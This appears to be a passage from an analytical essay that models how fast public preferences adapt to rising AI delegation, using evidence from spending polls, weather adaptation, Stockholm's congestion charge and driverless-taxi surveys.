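People differ in how much unwanted delegation they will tolerate. If tolerances follow a bell curve around 15 points with a standard deviation of 5, people no longer all start objecting at the same speed of 3 points a year. Once the gap has settled, 2 percent of people object when delegation grows at 1 point a year, 16 percent at 2 points, 50 percent at 3 and 84 percent at 4. A majority still objects only when growth exceeds 3 points a year. If firms or legislators give way when 30 percent of the public objects, the critical speed falls to about 2.5 points a year.

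A gradual rise in the number of objectors is hard to see as it happens. Stimson describes how Americans turned back toward government spending under Ronald Reagan. In 1980, 53 percent said the country spent too little on education and 10 percent said too much. By 1988, the figures were 64 percent and 4 percent. Most of the yearly changes were so small that they could have been chance, and few people in Washington noticed them. Stimson nevertheless thinks they had produced a dramatically different electorate by 1992.

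If people also adapt at different speeds, the outcome depends on each person's own critical speed. Suppose 40 percent of the public has firm views about AI, with α at 0.1 and θ at 10 points, and the other 60 percent hardly cares, with α at 0.4 and θ at 20. The critical speeds are 1 point a year for the first group and 8 for the second. At any speed between these, 40 percent of people object once their gaps have settled. Delegation could speed up from 2 points a year to 7 without raising that figure or producing a majority, and politicians might well take the steady 40 percent to mean that nothing had changed.

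Stimson's "zone of acquiescence", an idea from his book *Public Opinion in America* (1991), is the range in which the public lets politicians do as they like. According to Wikisum's *Stimson*, a set of graduate students' notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy, the public mood swings when politicians go too far outside this zone and prompt a backlash. *Tides of Consent* gives the reasoning without the phrase. Most citizens are comfortable ignoring politicians as long as they argue about "little changes around the edges". In Stimson's example of abortion, a proposal to require parental consent for under-age women excites only the minority who follow the issue, but he thinks a complete ban, or the removal of every restriction, would bring a huge public response.

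Stimson admits that radical changes like these almost never happen, because politicians know what would follow and hold back. He therefore infers the outer edge of the zone from their caution. Firms that extend AI delegation don't stand for election, and they may cross the edge without knowing where it is.

Stimson's abortion example also leaves open whether the zone moves, because it compares one small change with one enormous one. If the zone's edges stay a fixed distance from people's own preferences, meaning the public does not adapt, adding a restriction the size of parental consent every year would eventually provoke a backlash. If they stay a fixed distance from current law, meaning the public adapts at once, those restrictions could add up to a complete ban without a backlash.

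Stimson attributes acquiescence to inattention, which is different from putting up with something one dislikes. He suggests that perhaps 10 percent of people care about something the government does over a given period, and that many of the others borrow their opinions from someone they trust. If so, public opinion mostly reflects the attentive minority. If these people follow AI closely and remember how things used to be, the public's tolerance and adaptation rate will both be lower than a survey of individuals would suggest.

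When people adopt opinions from one another, the number of objectors may also rise in sudden jumps. *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013) models people who move toward opinions within a certain distance of their own, called their tolerance, and away from opinions beyond it. As this tolerance slowly drifts, opinions stay the same for long periods, until two camps suddenly merge. In the long run everyone ends up either in one moderate camp or in two extreme ones. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt that the rise from 2 to 84 percent would be smooth in practice.

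### Corrections that come too late

When delegation grows slowly, the public objects later, and by then it may have less power to act on its objection. A bank that has had no loan officers for 20 years cannot easily bring them back, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose leverage over firms and governments as AI replaces them. The simplest way to model this is to let κ fall linearly as delegation rises, from 1 when AI decides nothing to 0 when it decides everything.

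If delegation grows by 1 point a year from zero and adaptation is 80 percent, people object when delegation reaches 55 percent. If κ stayed at 1, growth would then slow and delegation would level off at 80 percent. If κ shrinks as delegation rises, growth never stops. To hold delegation still, public resistance would have to offset the full 1 point a year. The most it can offset with delegation held still is about 0.3 points a year, at 87.5 percent. There, the fixed part of the preference alone keeps the gap 2.5 points above the tolerance, but κ is down to 0.125. Growth therefore slows to a little under half a point a year, then speeds up again as the last means of resisting delegation disappear.

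When delegation grows 10 points a year, people object at 17 percent delegation, while κ is still 0.83. That is an advantage of fast growth, but resistance must then offset ten times as much pressure. The worst combination would be slow growth until people have lost the means to resist, followed by fast growth.

A straight-line decline in κ is only a convenient assumption. The response may also be weak from the start. Adam Aron, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, told Stone that even where many people know about the climate crisis, they don't necessarily act or demand that officials act. Better memory would then not help much, because the gap is already large and people respond to it only weakly.

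The model can also be used to estimate the benefit of preserving the means of correction. Suppose a law required banks to keep enough trained staff to take back lending decisions, and this kept κ from falling below 0.5. Delegation growing at 1 point a year would then stop at 85 percent instead of reaching 100.

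## What spending records show about moving preferences

The critical speed exists only if people's preferred level moves toward the actual one. Decades of American public spending records can be used to check this. Researchers who compare the General Social Survey's answers about spending with each year's budgets find that the preferred level of spending has risen a great deal, but it is much less clear how much of that rise was caused by increases in actual spending.

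### Defense and social programs from 1977 to 1991

Wlezien measured demand by *net support*, the percentage of people who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". He looked at how net support changed from year to year when Congress raised or cut a program's inflation-adjusted appropriation (the money it authorizes). He had 15 yearly changes for defense and 75 for social spending, which pooled big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare.

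Wlezien used net dislike of the Soviet Union, the percentage of Americans who disliked it minus the percentage who liked it, as a proxy for the preferred level of defense spending. For social programs, he used people's expectations for the economy over the next five years, because an optimistic public tends to favor more social spending.

Wlezien estimated that when Congress raised defense appropriations by 1 percent, net support for more defense spending fell by 2.70 points, with a standard error of 0.41. A 10-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union increased net support by about 7 points in the same year and 6 more in the next. The analysis used just 15 observations, but the 2.70 estimate fell only to 2.46 when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the biggest increases. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had found no such reaction in 1992. Wlezien thinks they missed it partly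 because they averaged all the polls taken in a year, whereas most of the public's reaction appeared soon after Congress decided.

People reacted far less to social spending than to defense spending. Except for welfare, changes in a program's own budget did not reliably affect demand for it. People did react to the five budgets combined, but a 1 percent rise in the total lowered net support by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defense. Wlezien argues that people learn in a general way that a president has cut "social programs" but seldom hear what happened to any one of them. Better-educated people reacted more strongly to social spending, while the reaction to defense spending was much the same at every level of education.

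A thermostatic response this weak is hard to detect. If Congress raised social appropriations by 10 percent in one year, net support would fall by about 2 points, but it typically differed from Wlezien's predictions by about 4 points. If people follow AI delegation only as closely as they follow the budget for big cities, their reaction could be too small to show up in polls.

Most of the public reaction to defense budgets was already visible in a poll taken in December, before the new money could have bought much. People were responding to news of a decision rather than to life with a larger army. Getting used to a level of spending should take longer, so a long enough record could in principle separate a quick reaction from slow adaptation.

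### The growth rate that leaves demand unchanged

Wlezien's estimates also show what would have happened if Congress had frozen the budget. For defense, with attitudes to the Soviet Union unchanged, the result is

yearly change in net support = 11.53 − 2.70g

where g is the growth of appropriations in percent. With a frozen budget, g is zero, and net support for more spending climbs by 11.5 points a year. At 2 percent growth it climbs by 6 points a year, and at 6 percent it falls by almost 5. It stays the same when g is 11.53/2.70, or 4.3 percent. This is the *zero-signal growth rate*, at which spending rises every year and the answers to the pollster's question do not change.

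For social programs, Wlezien divides an intercept of 1.38 by a slope of 0.17 and gets 8.1 percent. This version of his analysis accounts for the public's tendency to want less social spending when it sees a greater need for defense. The simpler version, with an intercept of 1.96 and the slope of 0.18, implies 10.9 percent. The social figure is therefore uncertain. If we treat the errors in the intercept and the slope as independent, its standard error is more than 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 for defense.

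Wlezien concludes that the amount of spending people want grows by about 4 to 8 percent a year after inflation. A defense budget that grows by 4.3 percent a year is 88 percent larger after 15 years, and the public is no more inclined to say "too much" than at the start. He calls the finding striking because these rates exceed the economy's average growth, and he thinks it may help explain why spending rose so much.

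The zero-signal growth rate resembles the critical speed, but people ask for more growth when it is below the zero-signal rate, whereas below the critical speed they tolerate growth they do not quite want. The outcome at higher speeds depends on why the preferred level rises, and Wlezien's numbers do not establish the reason.

### Rising by itself or following

Wlezien suspected "income effects", in which people want more of most things as they get richer, perhaps including public programs, but he did not test this. Because preferred spending grew faster than the economy, income could explain the growth only if richer people wanted an ever larger share of national income to go to these programs.

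The other candidate is adaptation, in which people get used to each new budget. Under the drift equation, once spending has grown at an average rate v for many years, the preferred level also rises by about v a year. It hardly responds to the budget of any single year. Let k be the number of points by which net support changes when the gap between preferred and actual spending changes by 1 percent. Wlezien's thermostatic subtraction then gives

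preferred level rises by itself at c percent a year: change in net support = k(c − g)
preferred level follows past spending: change in net support ≈ k(v − g)

If c equals v, these are the same line, so Wlezien's 4.3 percent could be the rate at which Americans came to want more defense spending for reasons of their own, or the rate at which they got used to higher spending.

A fitted line always passes through the average of the data. So if net support and the other variables end up about where they began, the zero-signal rate, which is the growth rate that leaves net support unchanged, must be close to the average growth rate of spending. This holds whatever moved the preferred level, so a match between the two rates is not evidence of adaptation.

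In the education figures that Stimson reported for 1988, far more Americans thought the country spent too little than too much. This counts against adaptation as the whole explanation, because a public that only followed a growing budget would lag behind it and want somewhat less than it had. Income, or a habit of wanting a little more than one has, may have kept the preferred level of education spending above the actual one.

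The two explanations come apart when spending changes speed. Suppose the defense budget has grown by 4.3 percent a year for decades and Congress then freezes it. If the preferred level rises by itself, net support for more spending climbs by 11.5 points every year for as long as the freeze lasts. If the preferred level follows, it starts at the same pace, but slows down as people get used to the frozen budget. With an adaptation rate of 0.2 a year, the total climb in net support would be:

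| Length of freeze | Preferred level rises by itself | Preferred level follows spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 points | 10 points |
| 3 years | 35 points | 26 points |
| 5 years | 58 points | 36 points |
| 10 years | 115 points | 50 points |

In practice, net support would reach its maximum before it climbed 115 points. Even five years of frozen budgets would barely separate the two cases. Net support for defense typically strayed about 7 points a year from Wlezien's predictions, or about 15 points over five years, while the two columns differ by 21. The freeze would also have to happen for reasons unrelated to opinion or income, so we would learn little from one that Congress imposed because voters were tired of military spending or because of a recession.

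It would also be useful to compare places where incomes grow at the same rate but budgets grow at different rates. If people adapt to spending, those whose budget grows faster should come to prefer a higher level. If only income matters, they should increasingly say that their government spends too much. In existing comparisons between countries, people in countries that spend more on unemployment benefits tend to ask for less additional spending on them, as they would if preferences were similar everywhere, but there is no clear relation for pensions. The pension result is ambiguous, since countries may spend a lot on pensions because their citizens have always wanted to.

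The most direct method would be to ask the same people every few years what level they want, in fixed units. This is difficult for defense, because hardly anyone has a budget figure in mind. It might be easier for AI delegation, because people may be able to say whether AI should decide none, a few, half or most of a bank's loan applications.

The cause of the rise matters for the critical speed. Suppose that people adapt and also want c points more delegation each year for reasons of their own, perhaps because AI systems keep getting better. The gap then widens by v − c − αG a year and settles at (v − c)/α, so that

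critical speed = c + αθ

With the tolerance of 15 points and the adaptation rate of 0.2 from the earlier examples, a c of 1 point a year raises the critical speed from 3 to 4 points a year. If people do not adapt at all, α is zero and the critical speed is c itself. Any faster growth would widen the gap every year until people objected, however large their tolerance. Someone who mistook a preferred level that rises by itself for one that adapts to actual delegation would expect the gap to settle when it would keep growing.

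### Longer records with the same ambiguity

Later research uses a longer record and looks more closely at what moves the preferred level of spending. *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2019) examines why American demand for more welfare spending has stayed roughly level, even though spending has risen over the years and the public reacts to increases by asking for less. The preferred level must therefore have risen too. The paper finds that differences between individuals, such as age or education, explain little of the movement over time, while the economy explains a lot. Some economic conditions raise support for welfare in good times and others raise it in bad times, and growing income inequality dampens it. Together these factors account for the underlying trend.

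This supports the view that the preferred level moves for reasons other than spending. But national income and social spending rose together for decades, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues show that this is a serious problem. They measure net support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare from 31 surveys taken between 1973 and 2019, and use gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, as a proxy for the preferred level. Net support rises with GDP in all four areas, although the effect on education is too small to be sure of. When total social spending rises by $100 billion in 2012 prices, net support falls by about 2.4 points.

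Van Hauwaert and colleagues set out to explain why opinions on different programs tend to rise and fall together. The four series share a little over half of their variation. The researchers attribute this shared movement about equally to changes in the public's preferred level of social spending and to reactions to total social spending, and a smaller part to the president's party. They conclude that the preferred level has risen substantially since the 1970s.

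But GDP and total social spending rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.95. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues leave GDP out, the effect of spending changes sign, and people seem, if anything, to want slightly more spending when spending is higher. The thermostatic reaction appears only when GDP accounts for the rise in the preferred level of spending, so its size depends on whether GDP is the right stand-in for that level.

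One of their footnotes suggests that other stand-ins might do almost as well as GDP. In a model of average net support across the four areas, the effect of GDP is 1.76, measured in standard deviations. When they add a variable that counts the years, the GDP effect drops to 0.28, while the effect of spending barely changes. Much of what GDP explained was therefore an upward trend, which people's growing familiarity with large social programs would also produce. In a model that keeps the four areas separate, however, a yearly trend adds nothing reliable to GDP. This points toward income, but it is weak grounds for ruling out adaptation.

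Another possibility is that spending follows the preferred level. Van Hauwaert and colleagues expect this because the thermostatic model also has policy respond to opinion. This response also keeps net support stable while both levels rise. Wlezien saw evidence that policy follows opinion only loosely. Americans drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal one through the 1980s, and he argued that such long swings would not occur if politicians simply gave people what they asked for. Still, some of the close link between spending and preferences must come from politicians responding to voters, and that part is not evidence that voters adapt to what politicians do.

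### Opinions that ignore policy or move with it

The thermostatic model does not apply to every kind of opinion. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) sorts American issues into those on which the parties regularly disagree, those on which they mostly agree, and those that are part of long cultural shifts. On issues that divide the parties, people react mainly to which party holds the White House.

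In an earlier paper, Coggins and colleagues built 66 long opinion series and measured whether each moved away from the position of the president's party. Opinion did so on 20 of 21 partisan issues, though only about half of these movements were large enough to rule out chance. On the general scope of government, opinion moved away by about 0.8 points a year. It showed no reliable movement away on ten issues without a steady party divide, including space, Social Security and crime prevention. Wlezien estimated that a 1 percent increase in the crime budget cut net support by 0.09 points, which is the expected direction, but the standard error was 0.08.

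People evidently react to both the level of social spending and the president's party. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues take the president's party into account, the drop in net support from an extra $100 billion of social spending shrinks only from 2.4 points to 2.1. Having a Democrat in the White House lowers net support by about 3 points, as much as an extra $150 billion or so would. If people reacted only to the president's party, a program that both parties expand could grow at any speed without provoking a correction. This could happen even if people never got used to the program, because nothing would prompt them to compare what they have with what they want. People could still react much less to the growth of something with no budget and no party attached to it.

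On cultural issues, opinion moves steadily in one direction whoever is president. According to Coggins and colleagues, support for equality for Black Americans rose by about 3.5 points a decade, support for women's equality by 4.4 and support for gay people's equality by 6.8. Government policy moved the same way, and the public did not respond by asking for less equality, contrary to what a thermostat with a fixed setting would predict.

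Part of the change came from new generations. Among Americans born before 1895, 21 percent gave the strongest possible answer in favor of an equal role for women, compared with 70 percent of those born in 1991 or later. But people also changed their minds as they aged. Within the same generation, the share giving this answer rose by 0.63 percentage points a year, or more than 22 points over the 36 years of the survey. In the model of delegation, this would correspond to preferences adapting both because individuals change their minds and because younger generations replace older ones.

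These figures are shares of people who hold an opinion, not the levels of policy they prefer, so they do not give an adaptation rate. Atkinson and colleagues think social movements and powerful events changed people's values, policy followed, and the new policies then reinforced the trend. Only the last step resembles adaptation, and they do not measure it separately. AI delegation might become a cultural issue of this kind, but opinion could move in either direction. A campaign for human decision-makers could make people want less delegation every year while firms supplied more.

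Policies can also build their own support. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that welfare states are hard to cut partly because their programs create large groups who depend on them and will defend them. Breznau (2017), in *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*, combines this idea with the thermostatic model and argues that public opinion and social policy cause each other at the same time. He uses international surveys and social spending data to test whether such a system can be stable. He concludes that the self-reinforcing process Pierson described for welfare state growth also applies to cuts, so a smaller program can gain public support too.

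AI delegation could also win support by serving people well, which would raise the preferred level toward the actual one even if people never got used to delegation. A borrower who gets a loan in ten minutes from an automated system may immediately want the bank to keep the system. A loan officer who lost a job to it may object for years. A survey could tell the two processes apart by comparing these groups. If people get used to delegation, both groups should accept more of it over time, at similar rates. If delegation wins support by serving people well, borrowers' preferred level should jump at once, while loan officers' might never move.

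## How quickly people get used to a new level

We cannot tell from spending records whether voters adapt to budgets or budgets follow voters. The weather is a good place to measure adaptation because public opinion doesn't affect it. If people's idea of normal weather moves after the weather has changed, the influence can only have run from the weather to opinion.

### Weather that stops being unusual

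Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate*, measured how often Americans mention the weather on Twitter. They counted the tweets containing weather words in each county and week, using 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this method worked.

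Moore and colleagues used each county's average temperature for that week of the year between 1981 and 1990 as the reference. By the 2010s, late March, for example, had become warmer in some counties and colder in others. A late March that was 3 degrees colder than the reference was therefore new to some counties and familiar to others. If people compared the weather with the distant past, this cold would prompt as many extra tweets in both groups of counties. Moore and colleagues controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, the seasons in each state and permanent differences between counties, so the remaining differences mostly reflected local history.

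In the coldest quarter of Moore and colleagues' data, a week 3 degrees below the reference prompted extra tweets where it was new, but none where people had lived with such weeks for more than five years in a row. Cold weeks from two to eight years earlier made people less likely to comment on the present one, and those from two to four years earlier had the largest effect. Hot, humid weather lost its novelty even faster, but the cold weeks are better evidence. The researchers had fewer hot, humid weeks to study, and the effect shrank and became very uncertain when they included hot places with dry air.

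The gap equals speed times the average age of remembered levels, and this result puts that average age between three and five years. It would be five years if all seven years from two to eight back counted equally, and three if only the years from two to four back counted. With a tolerance of 15 points, the critical speed would be 3 to 5 points a year. The five-year adaptation time in the earlier examples is therefore at the slow end of the three-to-five-year range.

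Moore and colleagues then applied the moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate in this century under very high emissions. The warming is enormous compared with the fixed average of 1981 to 2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect under the moving baseline, and 26 percent of years are cooler. The average-age rule explains why. If a country warms by 5 degrees over a century, or 0.05 degrees a year, and the remembered years are four years old on average, the felt warming is 0.2 degrees, however hot the country has become. If yearly swings follow a bell curve, a 26 percent chance of a cooler year than expected means that the felt warming is about 0.64 of a standard deviation.

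People who tweet are not the whole public, and what they find worth mentioning may differ from what they want the government to do. There is some sign of a link to political opinion. Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county's weather was compared with its recent past, even after allowing for the county's warming since the 1980s, though they call this an initial result. They also expect storms, floods and wildfires to stay remarkable for longer than average temperatures do.

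Maibach told Stone that he thinks long-time residents do notice such changes. This does not have to contradict the tweets, because someone may remember the winters of the 1980s when a researcher asks and still not think this one worth posting about. But if nobody's baseline reached back more than eight years, older and younger people would perceive the same changes, and the research Stone describes found that they do not. People probably still give some weight to old memories. That weight could be too small to show up in tweet counts and still lower the critical speed a great deal.

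### Noticing less and minding less

Moore and colleagues also tested whether people stopped mentioning unusual weather because it no longer bothered them. They used two standard programs to score the positive and negative words in tweets that did not mention the weather. These tweets became gloomier in weeks of unusual cold or humid heat. They were still gloomier after five to ten years of such weeks, when people had long since stopped commenting on the unusual weather, and Moore and colleagues found no fading of the effect within the 15 years they could examine.

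So noticing less is different from minding less, and the model needs a separate term for each. Let B be the level of delegation that people regard as normal. Then

surprise = L − B, where B follows L at the adaptation rate α
opinion gap = L − L*, where L* may follow more slowly or not at all

The basic model assumes that people who are no longer surprised by a level no longer object to it. In the weather study, B took three to five years to catch up, but the preferred temperature apparently did not change.

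Suppose people adjust to AI delegation as they do to the weather, with α at 0.2 for surprise and zero for the preferred level, and delegation grows by 1 point a year. Surprise settles at 5 points, while the opinion gap widens by a point every year, reaching the tolerance of 15 points after 15 years and 30 points after 30 years. If people act whenever the gap exceeds their tolerance, there is no critical speed, because even the slowest growth eventually exceeds it. If they act only when they are also surprised by 15 points, growth below 3 points a year is never corrected, although most people come to dislike the result. At 10 points a year, both the opinion gap and surprise exceed 15 points within two years.

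A public like this would have two separate thresholds, as the yeast cells did. Publishing a yearly figure that compares delegation with its level in a fixed year might remove the speed condition, because people would no longer have to rely on B. Pollsters could look for this kind of public by asking people whether AI decides too much and, separately, what the country's most important problems are. If a growing share say AI decides too much but hardly anyone names it among the most important problems, surprise has faded but the opinion gap has not.

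However, cold weather may be a poor guide to how people get used to delegation, because the body keeps feeling the cold. People might more easily stop minding a rule or a service.

### A charge that became popular

In January 2006 Stockholm started charging drivers who crossed the boundary of the inner city during the day. It was a trial, which a small Green party had obtained in return for supporting the national government, and the city's mayor had promised voters that there would be no such thing. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges:

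| Survey | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43 percent |
| 2005, before the trial | 34 percent |
| April 2006, four months into the trial | 53 percent |
| December 2007 | 65 percent |
| 2010 | 67 percent |
| 2011 | 68 percent |

The city switched the charges off before the September 2006 referendum, in which 53 percent voted to keep them. The charges returned about a year later.

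Support rose by 34 points from its low. It had risen 19 points after four months, which implies an adaptation time of about five months. By December 2007, 23 months after the start, it had risen 31 points, which implies nearly ten months. But drivers had paid during only eleven or twelve of those 23 months, and counting only those gives about five months again. These estimates track the share of supporters, not people's preferred level, but the timing should carry over if people's tolerances follow a bell curve, because the opinion gap then shrinks almost in proportion to the fall in opposition from two thirds to one third.

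The size of the change carries over less well. Opposition fell by about half, but the gap may not have closed by half. With the tolerances from the earlier example, which average 15 points with a standard deviation of 5, opposition of 66 percent corresponds to a gap of about 17 points and opposition of 32 percent to a gap of about 13. That means only about a quarter of the gap closed. With a standard deviation of 10, a little under half of it closed. Either way, adaptation in Stockholm was very fast but far from complete.

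### Learning that it works, or getting used to it

Support did not closely follow belief in the charges' benefits, although the usual explanation for the change is that people saw those benefits. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 percent, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent. If this explained the change, support should have risen because more people came to believe that the charges worked. Eliasson found that belief in the benefits increased when the trial began, but by too little to explain a jump of almost 20 points in support. Between 2006 and 2007 belief stayed the same while support rose by another 12 points. By 2010 and 2011 belief had dropped back to roughly its 2004 level, but support had not dropped.

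Support also rose within each group. Among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion, it more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15 to 53 percent. Support among people without a car dipped and recovered in the same way. Groups with different stakes therefore moved in parallel. Borrowers and loan officers would do the same if they were getting used to automation rather than responding to its results.

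Support may have risen because people learned that the costs were smaller than they had feared. Eliasson thinks this contributed, since the predicted chaos on the trains and ring roads never came, but he doubts that it can explain a rise that lasted for years and included people the charges barely affected. The share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charges also went from 3 to 42 percent once the trial had started, and every party in the city eventually came to support them. These changes make it hard to say how much of the remaining rise in support came from habit.

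Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) used a two-wave postal survey there to separate the possible causes of the change in attitudes. They concluded that the main cause was *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever arrangement already exists, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes improved both among residents who changed how they traveled and among those who paid. In the model, status quo bias is adaptation with a very high α.

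The reasons people give don't settle the matter. Maria Börjesson told KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, about a "feedback loop" in which people who like the charges come to believe that they work, and people who believe that they work come to like them. People's memories are also unreliable. In 2006, 29 percent of Eliasson's respondents said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13 percent remembered doing so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Someone who has adapted may sincerely report having always held their current view, so only repeated surveys can detect the change.

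People who have got used to one level may not accept the next. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support for the charges in Stockholm had passed 70 percent by 2013. In January 2016 the peak charge rose by 75 percent and drivers began paying on a bypass that had been free. Support fell to 60 percent, its first drop since the trial, even though the press hardly covered the increase. The model predicts such a fall after a second jump. Support for charging on the bypass itself rose from 47 to 53 percent once the charge was in place.

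Gothenburg fits less well. Support there rose from 27 percent just before the launch to 51 percent in a poll in the autumn of 2014, although 55 percent had voted to abolish the charge in a referendum that September. Politicians kept it because they needed the revenue for a large construction program, and in January 2015 they raised the peak charge by 22 percent. With an adaptation time like Stockholm's, support should have dipped and recovered within a couple of years, but by Börjesson's account it was still declining. She suggests that Gothenburg never had much congestion to relieve and that many residents depend on their cars. If so, residents may have learned from experience that the charge brought them little benefit.

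### Driverless taxis

The closest case to AI delegation with repeated polls is the driverless taxi, which takes over work that a person used to do in full view of the public. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, began commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, according to the City of San Francisco. GrowSF, a local political group that supports the taxis, asked voters twice whether they supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city. Support rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, and opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent (*Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025). The first poll reached only 458 voters, but a change of more than 20 points is far outside its margin of error.

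If opposition were fading toward zero at a constant rate, this drop over 22 months would imply an adaptation time of a little over three years. If it were leveling off at 18 percent, the adaptation time would be under two years. The 18 percent is the share who were negative about self-driving cars in a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, published in 2026 and reprinted by Mass Transit. Another 42 percent called the cars a good thing and 39 percent had mixed feelings. The Chronicle and GrowSF asked different questions, so their polls don't show whether support changed. Between the two polls, a blackout in December 2025 left more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark intersections and in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That might have reduced support for Waymo.

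Both GrowSF polls were taken while the service was expanding. In the basic model, a gap that starts at zero can only widen while delegation grows. For it to shrink, either the launch must have opened a large gap that later growth was too slow to maintain, or the taxis must have won people over by working well. The reasons supporters gave suggest the second explanation, as 30 percent said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18 percent said they were dependable or efficient. But the Stockholm case is grounds for some suspicion of such reasons.

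Outside the cities that have self-driving taxis, opinion has hardly moved in their favor. The motoring association AAA asks American drivers every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Three quarters were afraid in 2016 and again in a later survey, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. The share was 55 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet (2023), and 66 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2025 drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis and private cars, and more comfortable with fully automated trains. They also came to prefer and trust systems that assist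 a human driver, which many had used by then.

That is roughly what we would expect if people adapt to what they live with. Most Americans have lived with news about driverless cars but not with the cars themselves. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 percent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the city's residents would accept Waymo's tests only with a human at the wheel. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports that 52 percent of consumers in places where Waymo operates think robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere.

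Comparisons like the last one cannot show that exposure changed anybody's mind. In Bishop's survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, against 5 percent of those who had not. But the comfortable riders make up only 2 percent of all adults, and 7 percent of adults are that comfortable, so the riders could have come from people who were already at ease. Living near the service isn't enough to make people comfortable with it. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of 1,280 county residents had used such a service and most doubted its safety.

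Some preferences may not change at all. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 72 percent would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of the others. But three quarters of all respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and just as many wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to want these things as people who had not. This looks like the part of a preference that stays fixed under incomplete adaptation, since passengers seem to accept the machine's driving more readily than losing the ability to overrule it.

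### The adaptation times together

The times below are rough, because most of them come from shares of opinion and two or three dates.

| What people had to get used to | Adaptation time | How far they adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual weather, as something to remark on (Moore and colleagues) | 3 to 5 years | Completely, in cold weeks |
| Unusual weather, as something unpleasant (Moore and colleagues) | None visible in 15 years | Not at all |
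| Stockholm's charge of 2006 (Eliasson) | 5 to 10 months | Half of the opponents, perhaps a quarter to a half of the gap |
| Stockholm's increase of 2016 (Börjesson) | Unknown | Support fell from over 70 to 60 percent |
| Gothenburg's charge of 2013 (Börjesson) | Unclear, as support never settled | Support rose from 27 to 51 percent, then declined |
| Driverless taxis in San Francisco (GrowSF) | 2 to 3 years | Opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent |
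| Driverless cars in the United States (AAA Foundation) | None visible from 2019 to 2025 | Comfort fell |
| Cars without manual control (Batur and Pendyala) | None visible | Riders want control as often as others |

The last column matters more than the middle one for the critical speed. Based only on Stockholm's five to ten months, delegation could grow by 18 to 36 points a year without people objecting. But if only a quarter of the gap ever closes, the fixed part of the preference leaves a gap that reaches a tolerance of 15 points once delegation has risen by about 20 points, or about 28 if nearly half closes. Beyond that, people object however slowly delegation rose, unless they have also stopped noticing the rise.

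## Models and experiments on small steps

A government or firm that knew the critical speed could deliberately stay below it, and AI developers already choose a pace when they release models in stages. Political scientists have studied whether small steps lower resistance, mainly in cases where elected leaders weaken democracy bit by bit, which they call democratic backsliding. This work concerns courts and elections and assumes a leader whom voters can punish, whereas often no single person or group is responsible for AI delegation. It is still useful because it shows that small steps can lower resistance for several reasons, and people getting used to change is only one of them.

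### Steps that people want and steps they put up with

Economics has a theory of how people come to value what they have. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls preferences *adaptive* if getting used to a change never turns people against it. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. In one version, the level z that a person is used to follows the actual level x according to dz/dt = α(x − z), which is the drift equation again.

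Von Weizsäcker studies *improvement sequences*, in which people want each step when they take it, even if they would have refused to go the whole way at once. Suppose that, because automated loans are quick, people always prefer a level of delegation 5 points above the one they are used to, and like other levels less the further they are from this preferred level. Someone used to 10 percent likes 15 best and would refuse a jump to 60. But once used to 15, the same person wants 20, and ten welcome steps lead to 60.

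Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet a few technical conditions, such a sequence never returns to its start. The proof is short if we can measure satisfaction by a number, and if people are most satisfied with any level once they are used to it. Let U(x, z) be a person's satisfaction with level x when used to level z. For two steps, from x₀ to x₁ to x₂,

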